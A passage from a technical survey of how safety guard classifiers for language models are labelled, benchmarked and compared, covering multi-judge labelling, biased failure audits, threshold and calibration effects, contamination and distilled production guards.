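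Unanimous verdicts from the three models decided the labels for 20,133 conversations. Human annotators decided the other 12,327, using written definitions and standard examples from the original datasets. People therefore decided only 38% of the labels in GuardZoo, which Mo and colleagues call human-annotated. Having people relabel a random sample of the unanimous cases, without seeing the models' verdicts, would show how often all three models make the same mistake.

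The judges were reasonably independent of RouteGuard, the paper's own guard, which sends each conversation to one or more specialised guards. RouteGuard is built from Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and none of the judges comes from Alibaba. But the same procedure produced RouteGuard's training and test labels, so any labelling bias the three judges share would raise its score. The fairest comparison is with existing guards that Mo and colleagues trained on the same data. In that comparison, the largest RouteGuard scored an F1 of 91.5% on unsafe conversations, against 91.3% for the 8B Qwen3Guard.

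### Keeping the disagreement

*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used three guards, Qwen3Guard 8B, GuardReasoner-VL 7B and Llama Guard 4, to label requests about images and the replies to them. Wang and colleagues found enough disagreement between pairs of guards that they abandoned majority voting.

On a benchmark of 2,000 requests labelled by combining three judges' verdicts, GuardReasoner-VL reached an F1 of 86% and Llama Guard 4 only 61%, although each was one of the three judges. These scores exaggerate how much the judges usually disagree, because the benchmark was designed so that they had split on three fifths of its requests. The public release of *SafeAtlas-VL* includes each judge's verdict on every request and reply, so anyone can count the disagreements in any category.

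Qwen3Guard gives one of three labels, including "controversial", and the other two guards each give one of two, so there are 12 possible combinations of verdicts. Wang and colleagues ran the three guards on validation data from two labeled datasets, BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL, and measured the share of unsafe items for each combination. They then grouped the combinations into five levels.

| Level | Unsafe requests | Unsafe replies |
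|---|---|---|
| Safe core (all three say safe) | 2.7% | 6.6% |
| Safe-leaning, disputed | 21.1% | 29.8% |
| Boundary, uncertain | 55.8% | 48.5% |
| Unsafe-leaning, disputed | 84.7% | 76.9% |
| Unsafe core (all three say unsafe) | 96.5% | 96.6% |

The levels preserve information that a safe/unsafe label would discard. A request in the second level is about eight times as likely to be unsafe as one in the first, yet both would normally be labelled "safe". The first row also gives a figure for unanimous misses, though some of these may be errors in the datasets' own labels.

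In Wang and colleagues' human checks, reviewers judged 94.3% of 4,500 images, requests and replies correct, but they were mainly checking that each item made sense and fitted its harm category. In a separate study, five people assigned safety levels to 600 items. The dataset's level matched their most common choice exactly on 52.5% of items and was within one level of it on 83.8%.

The 8B guard trained on the dataset agreed with the reference labels more closely than its own training labels did. It matched the reference exactly on 59.8% of items and nearly on 91.7%. Because people supplied the reference labels, this is some of the clearest evidence that a guard can correct its teachers' errors. The theory predicts such a gain when many of those errors are scattered.

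The evidence that five levels work better than a majority vote is less clear. Training on all five gave an average F1 of about 78% on outside tests, against 68% for training on two labels. But the two-label version used only the unanimous items, so the comparison shows that disputed items are worth keeping. To show that the levels themselves help, Wang and colleagues would need to compare against a model trained on majority-vote labels for the full dataset.

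### Reviewing one's own failures

Developers have a fair reason to want a benchmark cleaned, because random label errors understate the differences between guards. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, guards that are correct on 90% and 80% of prompts appear to be correct on 82% and 74%, so the better guard's lead shrinks from 10 points to 8. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) gives the general rule that randomly flipping a share $\epsilon$ of the labels multiplies the gap by $1-2\epsilon$, but notes that label errors related to the model's scores could widen it instead.

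*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from Astroware AI, reports an audit of 1,420 of its guard's failures on English benchmarks. Reviewers checked each failure against HaloGuard's constitution, a written policy with 2,940 subcategories. They attributed 731 failures to wrong benchmark labels and 648 to real errors by the guard, and classified 41 as ambiguous. The paper doesn't identify the reviewers or say whether they were people.

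The paper then gives "de-noised" scores, which count the 731 in the guard's favour. For the smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters, F1 rises from 0.909 to 0.953 and the share of harmful prompts missed falls from 9.5% to 3.1%. (For the 4B model the paper lists two different raw miss rates, 7.7% and 9.6%, so the size of its improvement is uncertain.)

The problem is which items the reviewers saw. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts and 100 wrong labels, and guards A and B each classify 90% of the prompts correctly, with errors unrelated to each other or to the labels. Each guard appears to fail on 180 prompts, of which 90 are its own mistakes and 90 are wrong labels. On another 10 prompts, the guard and the label are both wrong, so the guard's answer is counted as correct.

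| Review, assuming perfect reviewers | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| A's failures, only A rescored | 91.0% | 82.0% |
| A's failures, both rescored | 91.0% | 89.2% |
| Every prompt | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Two equally good guards now look 9 points apart. Scoring B on the corrected labels too removes most of the gap, but some remains because the 10 labels that are still wrong all match A's mistakes. Reviewing only a guard's failures also can't lower its score, however poor the reviewers are. If they had tossed a coin for each of A's 180 failures, A's score would still have risen to about 91%.

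*HaloGuard 1.0* calls its de-noised scores conservative because reviewers checked only 63% of the false alarms and 74% of the misses in the latest round, and the rest still count as failures. But nobody reviewed the guard's successes, some of which may be undeserved because the guard matched a wrong label. The paper's main comparison properly uses raw scores for every guard, and on these the small HaloGuard leads the best competitor, PolyGuard, by 3.9 points. The paper gives no de-noised scores for other guards.

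Even careful reviewers can miss wrong labels if they see only a selected sample. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) changed a label only when all three human auditors agreed. They changed about 14% to 15% of the labels in samples of 150 items from BeaverTails and 270 from ToxicChat. But the auditors saw only items that the team's own system had picked out, so they couldn't find wrong labels that the system agreed with.

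Failures are still a good place to look for bad labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image benchmarks, found that 42% to 48% of the apparent errors of the five most accurate models were on images flagged as mislabelled. A fair review would start with every prompt on which any of the compared guards disagrees with the label. In the example, these 270 prompts contain 99 of the 100 wrong labels. The review would also include a random sample of the remaining prompts, since guards trained on similar data may share the benchmark's mistakes. It would then weight the results to account for the different sampling rates. Reviewers shouldn't see the existing label or any guard's output, and every guard should be scored against the corrected labels.

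### Wrong labels and different policies

A label is wrong if a careful reader applying the benchmark's own policy would change it. If the reader would keep the label under that policy but change it under the guard's, the two policies differ on what to forbid. HaloGuard's reviewers applied HaloGuard's constitution, so they couldn't tell wrong labels from policy differences.

The HaloGuard developers' published examples seem to include both labelling errors and differences in policy. "Write a plan for world domination" is hard to call harmful under any sensible policy. Whether "Tell me a joke about men" is harmful depends on whether the policy forbids jokes about a gender. The developers also state that an insult aimed at the chatbot should score near zero, because it doesn't ask for harmful help. ToxicChat's annotators labelled toxicity, so the same insult could correctly count as harmful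 there. Both HaloGuard models score lowest on ToxicChat.

The direction of the corrections fits this reading. The reviewers blamed the label for 77% of HaloGuard's apparent misses but only 3% of its false alarms. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes this to cautious annotators who mark borderline prompts as harmful. A constitution that permits more than the benchmarks do would produce the same pattern without any annotator mistakes. Every prompt that the benchmark forbids and the constitution allows would count as a miss and then, on review, as a wrong label. Gemini's changes to FutureAGI's text labels were just as lopsided and have the same two explanations.

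Wang and colleagues also suggest that their judges disagreed because some are less capable than others and because they apply different criteria. Their setup adds a third reason, since Qwen3Guard receives only the text while the other two also receive the image. "How do I use this?" is harmless with a photograph of a blender but may be harmful with one of a bomb, so Qwen3Guard can't judge the request from the text alone, whatever its policy.

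Training several guards on the same labels can give a rough idea of how much policy matters. Without further training, Llama Guard 3 8B scored an F1 of 69.9% on GuardZoo's unsafe conversations and Qwen3Guard 8B scored 80.2%. After Mo and colleagues trained both on GuardZoo's labels, they scored 90.5% and 91.3%, so most of the original gap wasn't a lasting difference in ability. Policy doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the guards evidently also learned features of their training datasets. On ToxicChat and OpenAI's test set, which Mo and colleagues relabelled by the same procedure but left out of training, the retrained guards scored only 66.1% and 36.9%.

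To separate labeling errors from policy differences, a team could have reviewers judge each disputed prompt twice, once under the benchmark's policy and once under the guard's. Labels that are wrong under the benchmark's own policy should be corrected for everyone who uses the benchmark. If a label is right under the benchmark's policy but wrong under the guard's, the team can keep it and report the prompt separately.

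The distinction matters just as much when choosing teachers. If one guard forbids insults, another forbids medical advice and a third forbids neither, a majority vote permits both, even if the developer wants both forbidden. Adding guards could change the outcome without bringing it closer to the developer's policy. The developer has to write the policy first, then choose teachers that already apply it or can be instructed to.

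## Benchmark comparisons that use existing guards as baselines

An existing guard's policy also matters when the guard serves as a baseline. If a test counts insults as harmful but Llama Guard's policy permits them, a new detector that flags insults will outscore Llama Guard even if it is no better at recognizing harm. A team has to account for such policy differences and several other details before it can claim that its detector outperforms another.

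### What makes a comparison fair

The new guard and the existing one should judge the same items. Some items should be harmless, because otherwise a detector that flags everything gets a perfect score. The team should also state how it converted each guard's categories into the test's labels and how it chose each threshold.

The instructions around each prompt can also change the result. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% across seven instruction templates, while Qwen3Guard 8B's varied by only 1 point. The developer's template is the natural choice for a baseline, and a team that uses another should say so.

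A guard trained on the test prompts has an unfair advantage. Outsiders often can't see a guard's full training data, but a team comparing guards can list the overlaps it knows of and report the affected scores separately.

Using the same items also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose that guard A gets 850 of 1,000 prompts right and guard B gets 830. Each score has a margin of error of more than 2 points, so the intervals overlap. But prompts that both guards get right, or both get wrong, don't help to separate them. If $b$ is the number of prompts that only A gets right and $c$ the number that only B gets right, McNemar's test, which Young used to compare guards, calculates

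$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If the guards were equally accurate, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. With $b=40$ and $c=20$ it is 6.7, so A's lead is probably real. With $b=160$ and $c=140$ it is 1.3, so the same 20-prompt lead could easily be due to chance. Readers can't calculate the statistic from two published accuracy scores, which is a good reason to publish every verdict.

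### How a threshold can reverse a ranking

Two hypothetical guards judge 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts at two thresholds.

| Guard | Threshold | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 80 | 10 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.5 | 60 | 2 | 0.74 |
| A | 0.2 | 88 | 40 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.2 | 85 | 8 | 0.88 |

A beats B at a threshold of 0.5 but loses to it at 0.2, although neither guard has changed. It is fairer to choose each guard's threshold on separate data so that neither exceeds an agreed false-positive rate. If the limit is 10% and these are the only thresholds available, A uses 0.5 and catches 80 harmful prompts, while B uses 0.2 and catches 85. B is then the better guard for any team that can accept that many false alarms. The order might change at a stricter limit, so the team should pick the limit before it sees the results.

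### GuardBench

In *GuardBench* (2024), Bassani and Sanchez collected 40 safety datasets, including some in French, German, Italian and Spanish. They report F1 because they found that AUPRC puts too much weight on precision and hides differences in recall. But F1 measures each guard at a single threshold, so a guard with a badly chosen threshold may rank below one that is worse at separating safe from unsafe prompts.

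According to IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, the four best Granite Guardian models scored 85% or 86% on GuardBench, while guards from NVIDIA and Meta scored between 76% and 82%. IBM trained Granite Guardian only on English data, so its multilingual results probably depend heavily on the underlying language model.

A guard that ranks first on one benchmark isn't necessarily the strongest baseline. In the later test by Harsh and colleagues, an 8B Granite Guardian ranked fifth of 14 guards on recall and fourth on F1.

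### The test of 14 guards

Harsh and colleagues ranked their guards by recall because they considered missing harmful content worse than flagging harmless content. The table shows nine of the 14 guards. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published recall and precision, and the last row shows how a program that flags everything would score.

| Guard | Parameters | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
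|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 4B | 84% | 46% | 0.756 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 8B | 77% | 31% | 0.761 |
| WildGuard | 7B | 74% | 33% | 0.734 |
| MD-Judge | 7B | 71% | 31% | 0.720 |
| Granite Guardian | 8B | 69% | 25% | 0.726 |
| DuoGuard | 0.5B | 64% | 24% | 0.693 |
| ShieldGemma | 2B | 45% | 12% | 0.586 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 33% | 11% | 0.468 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20B | 25% | 7% | 0.380 |
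| Flag everything | none | 100% | 100% | 0.707 |

A program that flags every input would rank first on recall, and only six of the 14 guards beat it on F1. Recall alone is therefore a poor basis for a ranking. The false-positive rates are also uncertain, because a chart in the paper implies higher rates than those reported for every guard except Qwen3Guard, including 27% for Llama Guard 4.

When Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label counts as safe, its recall drops to 47% but its precision rises from 69% to 89%. ShieldGemma has a precision of 82% at about the same recall, so Qwen3Guard is the better of the two at that setting, which the ranking does not show.

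The mixture of prompts also favours some guards. About 73% of the unsafe items are toxic text fragments from RealToxicityPrompts, and many are merely rude. Llama Guard 4 caught 81% of the violent items but only 12% of the profane ones, which is unsurprising because its taxonomy has no category for swearing. Qwen3Guard, the overall winner, caught only 55% of the 154 forbidden requests from the StrongREJECT dataset, while the next four guards caught all of them. A team that wants to stop harmful requests could reasonably choose any of those four over Qwen3Guard.

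Harsh and colleagues found almost no relationship between a guard's size and its recall, with a correlation of 0.21. But fourteen guards are too few to rule out a relationship, since the 95% interval runs from about −0.36 to 0.67. Differences in the guards' policies and training data could also hide an effect of size.

Comparing guards of different sizes from one developer removes some of these differences. In Young's test, Llama Guard 3 1B was more accurate than the 8B version (60% against 48%). The 1B guard caught 58% of harmful prompts and passed 64% of harmless ones, while the 8B guard caught 22% and passed 97%. Recall minus the false-positive rate is about 0.2 for both, so the main difference is that the smaller guard flagged more prompts of both kinds.

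### Guards and general models on identical items

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) follows more of the rules for a fair comparison than most studies do. Hu tested four guards and six general-purpose language models on the same items, about 200 from each of seven public benchmarks. Roughly half of the items were harmful. Hu also released every verdict and confidence score.

A published table shows how each benchmark's labels become "flag" or "do not flag". In ToxiGen, for example, people rated statements for toxicity from 1 to 5. Ratings of 4 and 5 became "flag", 1 and 2 became "do not flag", and Hu left out the 3s. Leaving out the 3s makes the labels more reliable but the test easier, because it removes the borderline cases.

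Hu checked the mapping by having two language models relabel 150 items. Their agreement with the mapped labels, corrected for chance, was 0.89 and 0.87. It was only 0.68 and 0.61 on the Aegis benchmark, where the labels may be less clear. (That check covered just 25 Aegis items.)

Hu left the Ethics benchmark out of the guard comparison because guards aren't built to judge everyday morality. The table shows error rates averaged over the other six benchmarks.

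| Model | Type | False alarms | Misses | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | Guard | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | General | 20% | 9% | 14% |
| Gemma 2 9B | General | 28% | 8% | 18% |
| Aegis 7B | Guard | 19% | 17% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | General | 16% | 23% | 19% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Guard | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | General | 40% | 11% | 25% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Guard | 4% | 50% | 27% |
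| OLMo 2 7B | General | 11% | 50% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 82% | 9% | 46% |

Hu compares each guard with the general models' average false alarm rate of 33% and concludes that guards raise fewer false alarms than general models. Llama 3.1 8B flagged almost everything, and without it the average falls to 23%. All four guards still have lower rates than that, but one general model, Qwen2.5 7B, raised fewer false alarms than the Aegis guard.

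WildGuard had the lowest average error of the ten models, but one of the six benchmarks overlaps with its training data, and one overlaps with the Aegis guard's. Llama Guard 3 was about as accurate as a general model of similar size with no safety training for this task, so a new detector that beats only Llama Guard 3 may be no more accurate than a general model given a simple prompt.

A general model's verdicts can depend on how the question is worded, which is a weakness in a baseline. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 97% of the harmless XSTest prompts when "flag" was option A and 33% when it was option B. Hu tested four models on three benchmarks this way. In four of the 12 cases, swapping the letters made a model go from mostly raising false alarms to mostly missing harm, or the reverse. A team that uses a prompted model as a baseline should publish the prompt and try more than one version of it.

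The better guard also depends on the traffic. Hu estimates the cost of a moderator's errors as

$$R=(1-\pi)\,\text{FA}+\pi\lambda\,\text{Miss}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of items that are harmful, FA and Miss are the two error rates, and $\lambda$ is how many false alarms one miss is worth. If the two errors cost the same, Llama Guard 3 is cheaper than WildGuard whenever fewer than about 26% of items are harmful. If a miss is ten times as costly, it is cheaper only below about 3%. WildGuard's better average on a half-harmful test therefore doesn't make it the better choice for every product.

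### Whether a guard's probabilities are reliable

A guard is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured this for nine guards on 12 benchmarks. They sorted each guard's verdicts into groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE):

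$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\big|$$

where $n_m$ is the number of verdicts in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a guard gives 80 verdicts with an average confidence of 95%, of which 64 are right, and 20 with an average confidence of 60%, of which 12 are right. The first group is 15 points overconfident and the second is exactly right, so the ECE is 0.8 × 15 = 12%.

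Researchers usually regard an expected calibration error (ECE) above 10% as poor, and no guard averaged below that. WildGuard had the lowest average on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on replies, at 11.4%. Llama Guard 3 averaged 16.1% on prompts and 24.0% on replies. Most of the guards' verdicts had a confidence above 90%, whether or not they were right.

A guard could be accurate and still be poorly calibrated. On a set of prompts designed to get past safety measures, WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8% but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. Calibration also varied with the chatbot whose replies the guard judged. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 and 49.4% on replies from Solar.

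Some of this error probably comes from policy differences, because a guard that confidently applies its own policy looks overconfident when the test's labels follow a different one. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on OpenAI's, a gap that is hard to explain without a difference in policy.

When guards are poorly calibrated, comparing them at a shared threshold of 0.5 is unfair. Poor calibration can also make a guard a worse teacher, since soft labels help a student most when they are close to the true probabilities.

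Temperature scaling can often repair calibration with little effort. It applies a temperature, as in distillation, and the team chooses the value using labelled examples. Hu found that it reduced the general models' ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Liu, Huang and colleagues found that it also helped guards, mainly on replies. For prompts, contextual calibration worked better. This method corrects a guard's bias toward one answer and needs no labelled examples.

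Temperature scaling can improve a model's calibration without changing its verdicts or its ranking of prompts, so a well-calibrated model can still be a bad detector. Of the five models in Hu's main ranking, OLMo 2 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) but missed about half of the harmful items.

### Contamination or harder prompts?

Young tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new prompts. Qwen3Guard 8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while Granite Guardian 3.2 5B's fell only 6.5 points. Young suggests that guards may have been trained on the public prompts, though he adds that his data can't prove it.

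Accuracy is misleading here because about 38% of the public prompts are harmless, but only ten of the 145 new ones are. A guard that passes nearly everything would score much lower on the new set even if it detected harmful prompts equally well in both. We can estimate each guard's recall on each set from Young's overall results, but only as a range, because he doesn't report results for the ten harmless new prompts separately.

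| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard's fall reflects worse detection, since its recall dropped by at least 54 points. Llama Guard 3's 26-point fall in accuracy comes almost entirely from the mixture, and its recall hardly changed. The same is true of Granite Guardian 3.2's smaller loss.

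Young calls Granite Guardian 3.2 the best at generalizing, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set. He reports that it let through just 12.5% of harmful prompts. For most of the other harmful prompts counted as errors, it apparently gave no verdict that his software could read. A small gap between the two sets isn't a sign of robustness here, because a guard that fails to answer properly in both will also show a small gap.

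Contamination could explain why Qwen3Guard did so well on the public prompts, but not why it missed two thirds of the new ones, because training on one set of prompts doesn't normally make a guard do so badly on another. The low score has to come from the new prompts themselves, which Young deliberately made less explicit. Some may also break his policy but not Qwen's. His annotators' close agreement on the labels doesn't rule this out, because they all applied the same policy, while the guards' policies differ.

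**Harder prompts and differences in policy probably explain much of the gap, and contamination may explain some of it.** The three strongest guards come from different developers and all lost at least 30 points, which fits a general increase in difficulty. Contamination is still possible because all three developers could have used the same public data.

A better test would hold difficulty constant. Researchers could reword each public prompt, keeping its meaning and about the same explicitness, then have people confirm that the new versions are no harder to judge. A guard that had memorized the originals would do worse on the reworded prompts. A guard known not to have trained on the originals could serve as a control, since any drop in its score would come from the rewording.

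In Young's results, the best guards handled the new prompts far worse than their public benchmark scores suggested, whatever the reason. With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points, so the results are better evidence of a large drop than of the guards' exact ranking.

His scores also show that copying a baseline's score from another paper is risky. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 22% of the harmful prompts in this study and 74% in da Cruz Filho and colleagues' study.

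### Is a specialised guard a strong enough baseline?

On unfamiliar kinds of harm, a general model with a good prompt can be much stronger than existing guards. For *SafePro*, Zhou, Jangam and colleagues (2026) compiled 275 harmful tasks for AI agents that do professional work, adapting 195 from harmless tasks and writing the rest from scratch. In one task, the user asks for a memo that plays down a client's legal risks.

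The table shows how many of the harmful tasks each model recognized from the instructions alone.

| Model | Policy it received | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Its own fixed policy | 10.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Custom policy for these tasks | 50.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | Category definitions | 88.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Category definitions | 91.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Category definitions | 91.6% |

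Qwen3Guard's result mostly reflects what its taxonomy covers. The taxonomy is built around violence, hate and crime, so a misleading memo doesn't fit easily into it, and the guard couldn't take a new policy. The comparison with gpt-oss-safeguard is fairer because that guard received a policy similar to the general models' definitions, but the general models still caught far more.

Zhou and colleagues don't report how often the two guards flagged harmless tasks, so part of the difference could come from stricter thresholds. The general models' F1 scores of 93% to 95% imply a precision of about 98%, so they didn't reach their recall simply by flagging everything. But Zhou and colleagues had adjusted an earlier version of the prompt, which lacked the definitions, to keep every general model's false-positive rate below 4%, and they made no such adjustment for the guards.

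The definitions helped some models a lot. Gemini 3 Flash recognized 91% of the tasks with them and 73% without, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did about equally well either way. A weak prompt could therefore make a general model seem easier to beat than it is.

Guards also have gaps in coverage outside agent settings. *PolyGuard*, a dataset that shares its name with a multilingual guard, covers eight fields, including law, finance and computer code. Its developers tested 19 guards, and many had F1 scores that varied widely across types of risk.

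Larger general models usually cost more to run and take longer to answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, argues that a guard benchmark should report misses, false alarms, delay and cost together. That argument is sound, but the company developed its own guard benchmark with NVIDIA, which makes guards, so its rankings are worth checking against others. A small guard that is less accurate than Claude Haiku 4.5 may still be the right choice for a phone, but a paper that claims the best accuracy should compare against a well-prompted general model.

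### The baselines in a current paper

*UniGuard* (October 2026) shows how the choice of baseline affects a paper's main result. It trains the smallest Qwen3Guard, a 0.6B model, on 1,000 safety cases rewritten as prompts, replies, conversations and records of agents at work. It then compares the resulting guard with ordinary prompt guards, guards specialized for agents or custom policies, and two large general models.

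These are the F1 scores on three tests. ATBench contains records of agents at work, and the task in the other two is to decide whether an input breaks a stated policy.

| Model | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 | 23.6 |
| AgentDoG 4B | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard 4B | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 | 55.5 |
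| DynaGuard | 60.5 | 59.3 | 75.5 | 65.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.9 | 63.0 | 75.3 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 | 75.1 |
| UniGuard 0.6B | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 68.7 |

UniGuard's headline gain of 45 points is over the 0.6B Qwen3Guard, which was built to judge prompts and replies. UniGuard scores below the best specialist on each test, by 5 points on ATBench, 23 on PolicyGuardBench and less than 1 on DynaBench. Its average is the highest of the open guards, which is impressive for its size, but its lead over the next best is only about 3 points.

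The most informative baseline, the same small model trained on the same data without the paper's new methods, averaged 55.7. About 32 of the 45 points therefore came from ordinary training on inputs in the new formats, and the new methods added the other 13. Guo and colleagues used the same kind of control to measure what distillation added to ADRAG.

The developers converted every guard's labels to safe or unsafe, but in describing the baselines they don't explain how they converted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label. They also describe DynaGuard as an 8B model in the text and a 4B model in the results. Neither detail is likely to change the main conclusion, but someone trying to reproduce the scores would need both.

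### Hosted baselines that change

Unlike a downloaded guard, which stays the same until someone replaces the file, a guard that runs on its provider's servers can change without notice. Suppose a hosted guard caught 80 of 100 harmful prompts in January, and the provider retrained it in March so that it now catches 86. If a team's new detector catches 83 in June, and the team copies the January figure from an older paper, it will claim a lead when its detector is behind.

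Many researchers used Perspective API, a toxicity service, to score language models. Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* that its scores had shifted considerably as Google retrained it. Testing the same language models at different times led to different conclusions about them, so researchers couldn't safely compare scores from older papers with those from newer ones.

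Perspective API will shut down after 31 December 2026, with no direct help for users moving to a replacement (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, treat the closure as a lesson about research that relies on a company's service for its measurements. Harsh and colleagues' benchmark will keep its Perspective labels, but nobody will be able to generate matching labels for new prompts.

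The same risk applies to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the *UniGuard* comparison, since their providers can update or withdraw them. A team that uses a hosted baseline should run it at the same time as its own detector, record the date and exact version, and save every output. It should also include at least one downloadable guard, so later researchers can repeat part of the comparison when the hosted model is no longer available.

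## Distilled guards in use

Few companies publish how a small guard performs on their own customers' messages, but Prem AI, which sells private AI systems, and Sangfor, a Chinese security company, both have. The production figures below are the developers' own, and no outside team appears to have checked them.

### MiniGuard

MiniGuard has 0.6 billion parameters and takes the same instructions as NVIDIA's 8B Nemotron Safety Guard, so a company can swap one for the other. The table shows the main results from Prem AI's *MiniGuard-v0.1*.

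| | MiniGuard | Nemotron guard |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 on NVIDIA's test set | 0.893 | 0.897 |
| Macro-F1 on production data, relative to Nemotron | 91.1% | 100% |
| Estimated cost per million requests | $15.54 | $46.93 |

The first row is the source of Prem AI's headline claim that MiniGuard keeps 99.5% of the larger guard's accuracy. Prem AI says in its announcement that MiniGuard learned from the Nemotron guard's reasoning, but the technical appendix lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard 120B as the model that generated the reasoning. Another language model generated about 1,200 extra examples, and the rest of the data came from NVIDIA's public training set. The Nemotron guard may therefore be only a baseline here, not a teacher.

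Most of the improvement came from NVIDIA's data. Ordinary training on it raised the base model's macro-F1 from 0.525 to 0.850. Training with written reasoning added 3.6 points, although MiniGuard doesn't write reasoning in use. But DT-Guard lost accuracy when its developers trained it this way. Prem AI doesn't report repeated runs either, so it's unclear which result is more typical.

The benchmark predicted production performance poorly. Averaging the parameters of three saved versions of the model helped production more than any other step, raising the relative production score by 5.1, but it lowered the benchmark score by 0.1 points.

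### What a relative score hides

Prem AI hasn't published the Nemotron guard's actual F1 on the production data, either guard's recall or false-positive rate, or the number of messages. Very different guards could reach 91%. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 messages are harmful, and that macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless messages, as Prem AI seems to calculate it.

| Guard | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | Macro-F1 | Relative score |
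|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large guard | 80 | 20 | 0.889 | 100% |
| Small guard A | 58 | 20 | 0.809 | 91% |
| Small guard B | 80 | 60 | 0.811 | 91% |

Guard A lets through 42 harmful messages, about twice as many as the large guard, while guard B raises three times as many false alarms. A company choosing between them would need to know about this difference.

Prem AI doesn't say who labelled the production data. If the Nemotron guard did, its own score would automatically be perfect, and MiniGuard's 91.1% would measure agreement with it. Human labels would make the figure more meaningful, but if they followed NVIDIA's 23 categories, they would still favour MiniGuard over guards with other policies. That could explain part of its lead over the 8B Qwen3Guard, whose relative score is 82.1%.

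The production test may not be fully independent of the training data either. Prem AI's engineers studied failures on production data before they generated the extra examples. They say the test contains cases unseen in training, but do not report whether it excluded the messages they had studied.

The prices are estimates too. Prem AI assumed an H200 graphics card at $7.91 an hour, running at full load, with 95% of requests finishing within half a second. Under those assumptions, MiniGuard handles about 141 requests per second and the Nemotron guard about 47. Prem AI's *Small vs Large Guard LLM Models* lists about 119 and 44 on a cheaper card, the L40S. MiniGuard therefore costs about a third as much to run, even though it has only a thirteenth of the parameters. A company with light traffic might save less, because an idle card costs as much as a busy one.

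### How Sangfor found and labelled missed threats

Sangfor put a 1.7-billion-parameter guard into production on 30 March 2026. This first version was a Qwen3 model trained on about 200,000 Chinese and English records, mostly from Sangfor's security team. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company looked for threats that the guard missed between April and June, and follows the guard through six new versions.

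Some of the missed messages expressed a familiar kind of harm in unfamiliar wording. The security team learned about these from customers, internal tests and published research. Others used ordinary wording but concerned a topic missing from the training data, such as gambling. Customers reported most of those, and software searched for more by measuring how far each message was from the training data:

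$$s(x)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{x'\in N(x)}\big(1-\cos(x,x')\big)$$

Here $N(x)$ is the set of ten training examples most similar to message $x$, and the cosine compares the vectors that represent their meaning. The software kept messages that scored higher than 99% of the training examples and grouped similar ones. Staff reviewed any group with at least 30 messages.

This search would probably miss a blind spot that a guard inherited from its teacher. If the teacher had labelled harmful scenes from novels "safe", those scenes would be in the guard's training data, so new ones would look familiar and score low.

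Once the security team confirmed a threat, it wrote a description and supplied at least 30 examples. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1 then wrote about 4,000 more, half of them harmful. To cover unfamiliar wording, the models rewrote requests that Sangfor's staff had already labelled, and each new version kept its original's label. To cover new topics, the models were told to write either harmful or harmless examples, and each example was labelled according to that instruction. An automated check then compared each label with the security team's description of the threat, and DeepSeek-V4 wrote a justification for each label.

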